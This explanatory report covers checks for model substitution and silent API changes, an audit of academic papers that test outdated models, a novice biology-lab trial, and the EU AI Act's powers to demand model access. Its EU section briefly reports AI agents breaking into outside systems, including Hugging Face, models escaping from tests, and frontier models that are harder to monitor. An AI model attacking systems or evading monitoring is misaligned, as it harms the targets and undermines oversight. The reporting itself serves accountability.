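The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, serving the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. They then simulated audits of 200 requests each, with cheaper models answering 10 per cent of the requests. The method detected the mixture at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the predecessor of Qwen3.8-27B had replaced it, and in one of these the method detected nothing. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest choices, detected none of the 10 per cent mixtures on which the researchers compared the two methods.

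Both methods need the original weights to check that a host serves the right model. For closed models, an auditor can instead compare an unofficial seller's service with the developer's own. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made this comparison for "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three of the services closely.

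Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a "fingerprint" test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially written questions. A failure is good evidence of substitution but not proof, and it doesn't show what the seller intended. Scores for harmful answers ranged from well below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety researcher could have judged the model either safer or more harmful than it was. This is another reason to ask how Concordia AI reached the American models it tested.

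### Models that change after the test

Even the developer's own service may change. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for less conspicuous changes by monitoring 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over time.

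They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, including Lambda's hosted copy of Llama 4 Maverick. Closed models appeared more stable. The researchers saw no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but they detected one in xAI's Grok 4 and one in Microsoft's hosted copy of GPT-4o. They could not confirm what had happened in any of these cases. Lambda and another host, Nebius, declined to give details, and new hardware or software can shift the probabilities even if the weights stay the same.

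In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, provided the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims for cheap monitoring, for users who have only black-box access.

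Special hardware called a secure enclave could give stronger assurance by certifying which weights and software produced an answer. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the text a small model produced per second by less than 3 per cent. But the host has to install and offer the hardware, and the customer has to trust its manufacturer.

### What an evaluator should record

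"We tested Llama 4 Maverick" could refer to Meta's experimental version, the published weights, or Lambda's service before or after its suspected change. Readers need more detail to know which system a result describes.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Full version name and, for downloaded weights, a hash | Which model the evaluator tested |
| The service used and who runs it | Whether the answers came from the developer, a host or a reseller |
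| Numerical precision of the weights, if the host discloses it | Whether the model was quantised |
| Temperature, standing instructions, scaffold and safeguards | Whether someone else can repeat the test |
| Date and time of each run | Whether the test came before or after a known change |
| Number of variants tried and the rule for choosing one | How much of the score may be luck |
| Whether the public can get this version | Whether the result applies to ordinary users |
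| Saved answers to a fixed set of prompts, with probabilities where available | Whether a later version still behaves the same way |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator of a closed model can't calculate one because she doesn't have the weights. The developer could give her a hash of the checkpoint she tested and publish another for the model it releases. Matching hashes would show that the weights were the same, provided the developer had calculated both honestly. They would not cover filters or standing instructions, which the developer can change without changing the weights.

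Evaluators can check for changes with less cooperation from the developer if they save a model's answers. When SecureBio tested checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, it could have saved ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts, then given the same prompts to the public version. A clear difference between the two sets of answers would show that something had changed, but not whether the model had become more dangerous.

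## Academic studies of superseded models

Many academic papers omit the version, date or settings of the model they tested, and newer models have often overtaken it by the time of publication. Doctors, lawyers and officials still rely on these papers to learn what AI can do in their field. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how far behind the tested models are in *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September).

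### How the audit works

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They concentrated on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and grouped everything else together. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and recorded which models the paper had tested and how it worded its conclusion. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that the researchers could get in readable form.

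The researchers scored the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each paper's gap is

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model tested.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had the highest score, 150 points. A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142 points) later that month would have a gap of eight points. If the paper also tested GPT-5, its gap would be zero, even if most of the paper was about Claude.

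Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap into temporal lag and tier lag. Temporal lag comes from testing a model that was once the best but has since been surpassed, and tier lag comes from testing a weaker model of the same generation. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the less capable Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a study of Sonnet alone was behind from the start.

Their third component is unreported settings, such as whether the model could reason at length before answering, search the web or run code. The ECI gap doesn't account for these settings, because Epoch takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings for which it has results. If a researcher switched reasoning off, the system she tested was further behind the frontier than its gap suggests.

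To illustrate how much this could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on a software benchmark and apply nine downgrades, which lower it to 9.9 per cent. This is weak evidence about settings because only three of the nine steps rest on measurements from that benchmark, and all three also switch to an older model. The researchers estimated the other six from the closest public results they could find.

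### Ten points behind the best model

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers whose model had a score. Only 2,174 of these papers, or 17 per cent, tested the best public model.

The median gap is 10.45 points. That is about a third larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later and which scores 149.9. It is smaller than the 12.63 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The frontier advanced by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap is about ten months of progress. On Chatbot Arena's scale, it is 94 points, so visitors would prefer the best model's answer about 63 per cent of the time.

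The gap between the tested models and the frontier grew by 4.07 points a year on average (12,242 papers), so the tested models improved at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. Growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. GPT-4 was the most common model in papers from 2024, and the best public models were probably only slightly better when researchers ran those tests. By early 2026 the most common model was GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. Anyone citing the audit should take these figures from its results section, because its abstract gives different ones (10.85 points and 5.53 a year).

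The estimate of tier lag is sensitive to release dates and to the choice of index. In 4,014 papers, researchers could have used a stronger model from the same family released within 90 days of the one they tested, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. For 2,588 of these papers, the tested model was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the stronger one was GPT-4. The audit's table puts those releases exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the limit. Changing that date lowers the median to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis's index, the median tier lag is zero.

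Most papers left out important settings. The table gives the results along with the number of papers behind each one.

| What the paper states | Share of papers (%) | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2 | 524 on reasoning models |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2 | 1,044 on reasoning models |
| The test date, in the full text | 18.4 | 4,757 |
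| Every setting that applies to the model, in the full text | 1.2 | 3,052 |
| A conclusion about AI or language models in general, in the abstract | 52.5 | 18,565 |

### Conclusions about "AI" in general

A class-level claim is a statement about "AI" or "language models" in general that rests on tests of particular models. In a composite example from Gringras and Salahshoor, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, on written diagnostic cases with no reasoning or web search, and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A headline then reads "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who sees it can't tell that the finding concerns one small model.

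The figure of 52.5 per cent includes a correction for DeepSeek's mistakes. DeepSeek flagged about 42 per cent of abstracts as making class-level claims. A comparison with human labels showed that it caught about 75 per cent of such claims and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the other abstracts. If x is the true share, then

0.42 = 0.75x + 0.05(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.53. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate version of this correction. It depends on the human labels, and using only one of the two coders' labels would have given 50.2 or 58.6 per cent. The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim rose by about 23 per cent a year.

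Some of these claims may be well founded. The audit counts a paper that tested a dozen leading models the same as one that tested a single weak model. A claim about AI in general is also easier to justify when it is a claim of success, since one model doing a task shows that AI can do it.

The researchers also counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, had at least one weakness in their settings or reporting, and drew a class-level conclusion without comparing the model with people. In fields where one would expect a human comparison, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9 per cent) met all three conditions. The share depends heavily on the definitions. It rises to 36.8 per cent of 7,717 papers if the third condition requires only either a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison. If the second condition instead requires all three of the listed weaknesses in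 settings, only one of 9,434 papers qualifies.

### Dates, "ChatGPT" and other assumptions

Identifying the best public model at the time of a test requires the test date, which most papers don't give. For those that don't, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers that stated a usable date and whose model had a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main figure.

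| Assumption | Median gap (points) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 12,668 |
| Unknown test dates fall on the day of publication | 14.84 | 12,671 |
| Unknown test dates fall 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 12,649 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 | 746 |
| "ChatGPT" means the version typical at the time | 9.01 | 12,685 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 | 10,009 |
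| "ChatGPT" means the best model it then offered | 2.21 | 12,685 |

The assumed dates may be too late, because the 180 days cover only the typical delay between submission and publication, not the time researchers need to analyse their results and write the paper. If they usually ran their tests a year before publication, the median gap would fall to 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with stated dates. For preprints, which appear without peer review, 180 days may be too long, so the audit may understate their gap.

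Papers that state a date may also differ from the rest. In medicine 28 per cent of full texts state one, compared with 5 per cent in coding. Researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a current model. All the stated dates come from full texts, which are more often from 2023 and 2024 than the other papers are, and the gap was small in 2024. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers could separate these explanations. If their median rose to about ten points, the assumed dates would be the main cause of the difference, whereas if it stayed near 3.5, the main cause would be differences between the papers.

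ChatGPT has run on many models, and 1,897 papers named their main model only as "ChatGPT". The researchers assumed that all of these papers used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, even those published in 2025. They could check this assumption for 189 papers whose full text named the model. It had exaggerated the gap in 119 of them and made no difference in the other 70. Correcting these papers did not change the overall median, but they are only a tenth of the papers affected. The lowest figure in the table, 2.21 points, is also unrealistic, because it assumes that every study used the best model in ChatGPT, including models available only to paying customers.

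The search also missed many papers because it relied on keywords. To estimate how many, Gringras and Salahshoor sampled 9,379 records that their search had missed in two broad subject categories, and found 336 that belonged in the audit. Scaled up, this implies about 4,761 missing papers, compared with 7,138 that they had found in the same categories since 2023. Their coverage was therefore

7,138 / (7,138 + 4,761) = 0.60,

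or about 60 per cent. The missed papers had tested models slightly further behind the frontier, so including them would probably not shrink the gap. The estimate does not cover papers in other subject categories or in languages other than English.

The extraction of data from the papers was another source of error. The two authors coded a sample by hand to check DeepSeek's work, but they agreed with each other on a paper's main model only 72.3 per cent of the time. They would have agreed on about 13 per cent by chance. On kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, they therefore scored

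(0.723 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.68.

Their preregistered plan required them to stop and revise their method if kappa fell below 0.80, but they did not stop. They now use a fixed rule that selects the highest-scoring model each paper tested. On the hand-coded sample, this rule gave a median gap of 9.75 points, compared with 12.63 for the models people chose, so the rule does not seem to have inflated the result.

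Academic papers clearly tend to trail the frontier, since the median gap stayed positive under every assumption about dates and on all three capability scales. The gap also grew from year to year under every assumption, by between 1.83 and 6.03 points. Its size is much less certain than two decimal places suggest.

### Whether newer models would have done better

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study on a newer model. If a paper reports that GPT-4 misread half of a set of heart traces, their audit can show that a better general model was available, but not that this model would have read the traces correctly. Some failures come from ambiguous questions or missing information, which would make a stronger model fail too.

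If old models were making AI look worse than it is, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit checked this in 12,660 papers and found that the gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Negative papers had the larger gap in 2024 and in journals, but the smaller one from 2025 onwards. The audit therefore gives no good reason to dismiss negative findings about AI as a by-product of old models.

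This result also does not show that newer models would fail. The tasks differ between papers, and researchers may give stronger models harder tasks, which could hide an effect of model quality. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests from a random sample of negative papers with both each paper's original model and a current one.

Distance from the frontier also matters less to readers who want evidence about a particular product, such as a free chatbot. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with a frontier of only cheaper models, but they didn't have the past prices they needed.

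### Two reviews of medical research

An old model is only one reason a study may be a poor guide to practice. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style questions and 1,857 used simulated situations. The remaining 1,048 used data from real patients, but only 19 of them were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had a sample of fewer than 30.

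Chen and colleagues also found that models outperformed people in 33 per cent of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Exam questions are no more realistic when a newer model answers them. A hospital may well learn more from a trial of last year's model on its wards than from the newest model's exam score.

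OpenAI's models made up 65.7 per cent of those tested in these studies, so conclusions about medical AI up to late 2025 largely describe one company's products.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured delay in time rather than ability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records that named a model and allowed the calculation, they measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

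This method doesn't require guessing the test date, but it counts the time a paper spent in peer review. It also treats all models of the same age alike, although a year-old model may still be one of the best. The three reviews share some medical papers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Models get older even if researchers change nothing, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if papers had kept the 2023 mix of model families. The average age would then have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter, compared with the 0.329 they observed. The switch to newer families therefore offset

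(0.753 − 0.329) / 0.753 = 0.56,

or 56 per cent, of the ageing.

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence about treatment, but they tended to use older models than studies with other experimental designs. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this lag to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because 62 per cent of trials used a discontinued model family, while trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies.

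This argument is doubtful, since a trial can end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a current model, but the family was discontinued by the time the team published in 2025. The comparison among current families also rests on only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues count "ChatGPT" together with GPT-3.5, and only half of the 58 trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, so some of the supposedly outdated trials may have used a newer model.

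### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a rigorous trial describes only the models its participants used. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. Biosecurity experts worry about this because models already outperform specialists on written biology tests, but such tests don't measure practical laboratory skill.

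The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Participants worked alone and without written procedures. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

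The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with model help succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If model help had doubled the completion rate to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

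Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that model help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. People with model help also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with help and 55.3 per cent without.

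These results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. They are compatible both with no benefit and with a doubling of the success rate on a typical task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. The 2025 models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, so a model that gets these right might help much more. Higher scores on written tests since then don't show that it would, because the 2025 models already scored high and helped little. For the same reason, SecureBio's finding in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 outscored human experts on such tests doesn't settle the question. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026.

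Hong and colleagues put the date of the models in their title and conclusion, so a careful reader won't take the result for a permanent fact about AI. The trial also illustrates the 180-day rule. Counting back 180 days from the paper's date, 18 February 2026, gives 22 August 2025, the last day of laboratory work. That date could hardly be more accurate, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 only two weeks earlier. The best public model for most of the trial was an older one, and no single test date can represent the periods both before and after the release.

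### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items that a paper should report. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of the three core items. Reporting those three would usually take about two sentences.

| Subject | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| The model | Exact version (core); provider and method of access; test dates |
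| The comparison | Which model of the family and why; whether the paper is about the frontier, a product in use or a particular tier (core); what the model is compared with |
| The settings | Whether reasoning was on (core); how much reasoning; tools and search; scaffold; prompting |
| The results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The core items questionably leave out the test date. Missing dates are a major reason the audit leaves unclear whether the typical gap is nearer to 3.5 points or ten. A separate specification of the same checklist makes the version and the date its two compulsory items, and the researchers have not yet reconciled the two lists. Requiring the date is better because a reader who knows the exact version and the date can look up what else was available.

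If journals enforced the checklist, readers could tell which system a paper describes, and later audits would need fewer assumptions. An editor could also object when a paper tests only GPT-4o mini but presents its result as a finding about frontier models. That would help little if the abstract still made a claim about "AI", because many readers read only the abstract. The checklist's item on conclusions could address this, but it requires an editor's judgement and is not one of the three core items.

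Experience with existing rules suggests that enforcement matters more than the list itself. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for medical trials, already requires the version of the algorithm, yet half of the trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked did not identify it. Still, among all medical papers that named a model, the share that identified the version rose from 38.4 per cent in 2023 to 73.5 per cent in 2026. A review of 159 papers in leading medical journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 96.9 per cent gave the version but only 50.9 per cent gave the date.

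Full reporting would require a researcher who can afford only an old model to disclose that, but it would not make the study more current or its test better. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore want research funders to pay for access to newer models. Even when a study reports a version name, the model behind the interface may have changed.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model as better ones appear. This would keep the evidence more current, but the final result would average over several models and might not describe any one of them. Hong and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they let participants switch between models.

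Rerunning old tests on new models would answer the question that the audit leaves open, but a later team needs the original test questions and the exact prompts to do it. In the review of 159 medical papers, only 49.1 per cent gave the exact prompt. VERSIO-AI has an item for prompting, but none of its 13 items covers sharing the test questions.

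## The European Union's power to demand access

Research funders can pay for newer models that are on sale, but they can't make a company open a model it wants to keep closed. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include those behind the leading chatbots and agents.

The Act imposes further duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the potential to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the harms. Providers must test their models for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

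### From a request to a fine

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It has four main powers, each with its own conditions.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request gives its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer |
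| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | The AI Office has consulted the member states' AI Board, and either the information it has gathered is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, an evaluation has also raised serious and substantiated concern |
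| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to reply |

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can begin an evaluation without first requesting information if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information but has to justify the need, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*.

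The condition for taking a model off the market is less clear. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the Commission needs a serious and substantiated suspicion of systemic risk. The Act sets that requirement for measures that reduce a risk, while a withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

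The percentage fine exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, including for refusing access to its model.

Article 92 mentions access through interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, allowing the European Commission to ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which OpenAI's assessors did not get in November. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights to check a copyright policy.

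The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would record its tests, which would help keep the test questions out of later training data.

The rules on outside experts may cause more difficulty. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The people with the most practice at testing frontier models often have such contracts. Apollo, METR and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The agreements would not automatically disqualify these organizations, but a provider could raise them as an objection.

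### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how a company should test its models. The EU published a Code of Practice for this in July 2025, drafted by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They also promise to give the evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Depending on the test, this can mean access to a version with few safeguards, the model's reasoning traces or its internal activity.

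A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable for minor updates and unusual risks, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply. It also sets the terms it offers evaluators. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally because there was too little time, so a company that allows only a few days for testing may well find no suitable evaluator.

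"Appropriate" is also a loose standard. Under the Code it can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three levels of access. They suggest the lowest level for a minor update, the middle for a significant jump in ability and the highest for a step change. Their proposal does not bind the Commission, so a company could claim to comply while giving evaluators much less access than this.

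According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

### Four kinds of model

The Commission's power is clearest over a closed American model sold in the EU. The Act also applies to foreign companies that commercialise AI there (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after that cutoff, so it does not get the extra time.

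The main obstacle here is political. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The US government could also forbid a company to cooperate. In June it used export controls to stop foreign use of Anthropic's strongest models, and a similar order could force a company to choose between breaking American law and paying a European fine.

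If a company withholds a model from the European market, the Commission has a much weaker claim to access. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and "places it on the market", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Laura Caroli cited this requirement to explain why Anthropic had no obligations over Mythos Preview in April. But a model can be on the market without being on sale to the public. Supplying it to one European business as part of a commercial activity is enough, even if the business pays nothing. If any of Anthropic's 40 unnamed partners was using Mythos Preview in Europe, the Commission might have had a case once its powers began.

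This rule gives companies a reason to keep their most dangerous models out of Europe. The Commission can't demand to test a model that is kept out, although someone elsewhere could still use it to attack European systems. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 through talks with Anthropic, without the Commission having to settle the legal question.

An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act, and the AI Office counts the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek among those it supervises. The Commission can download the weights of their open models without asking, as CAISI did. It needs the developer only for what the download leaves out, such as training records, internal test results and unfiltered access to the developer's own service.

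A Chinese company with no office or property in Europe could ignore a request for access. The Commission could fine it but might be unable to collect the fine. The Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that refuses to cooperate might not appoint one. The Commission could order the company to withdraw its app from the European market, but copies of the weights would stay on other people's computers.

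The Commission has another option if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release. Under guidelines from July 2025, a European company that builds such a model into a product it sells in the EU counts as the model's provider. The Commission could then send its questions to that company, which would probably know little about how the model was trained.

Models used only inside a company are the hardest legal case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. *‘AI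 must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers say the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

Others think the Act may reach some internal models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, identifies four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering internal use and tests them against objections, particularly the research exception. The Act's preamble also offers some support. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products may not qualify for this exemption.

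A second argument comes from the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company trains a base model, sells one version and keeps another for research, the research version might, on this reading, count as part of a model already on the market.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, most of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the exemption could cover most of the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so the Commission can more easily ask how OpenAI contains and monitors it. OpenAI's answers may reveal something about the unreleased model.

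Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the term may not cover the agent's attack on a real company, which OpenAI had not planned. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

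### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The exact date is uncertain, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

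In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models once people are using them. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests. The Commission called each one a "simple request for information". Companies may ignore requests with that name under a separate procedure for AI systems, but Mondaq describes those sent to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding.

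OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public learned of them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews reported that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had also named both companies as recipients of the requests.

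In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92. It may not have needed to yet, since it was still collecting answers, and an inadequate answer would give it grounds for an evaluation. But so far it is known to have obtained only the companies' own accounts, which it can compare with one another and with public reports.

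The AI Office may also lack the staff for many evaluations. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. tportal reports 37 in the unit. By either count, the unit is much smaller than Britain's AISI. In July, the EU announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, though only some of them may work on safety.

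Pay is one reason for the difference. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. The office has since filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, and it can appoint outside experts for a particular evaluation.

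### European teams inside the laboratories

Hungary wants the EU to go further. In October it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of European experts who would work with developers while they were building and testing a model. The team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a dangerous model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that voluntary promises are not enough.

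The evaluators would need security clearance, and Hungary also wants national contact points for when a company loses control of a model, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that developers would have to accept the evaluators. This is the main difference from OpenAI's programme, where the company chooses its assessors and can limit what they see.

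The proposal would address the biggest gap in the Act by letting the team see models that the research exemption may cover. For the same reason, it would probably need a new law. It would also be hard to carry out because most leading laboratories are American. The White House recently objected to British testers receiving new models before US agencies had tested them, and it might object more strongly to European officials who could halt an American company's work.

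Finland and Estonia have made a more modest request than Hungary's plan, asking for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models. That capacity would make the EU's existing powers more useful whether or not it adopts Hungary's plan.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Access would not settle every dispute. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive, and when to stop testing. They can present these choices as technical and don't have to disclose them as decisions.

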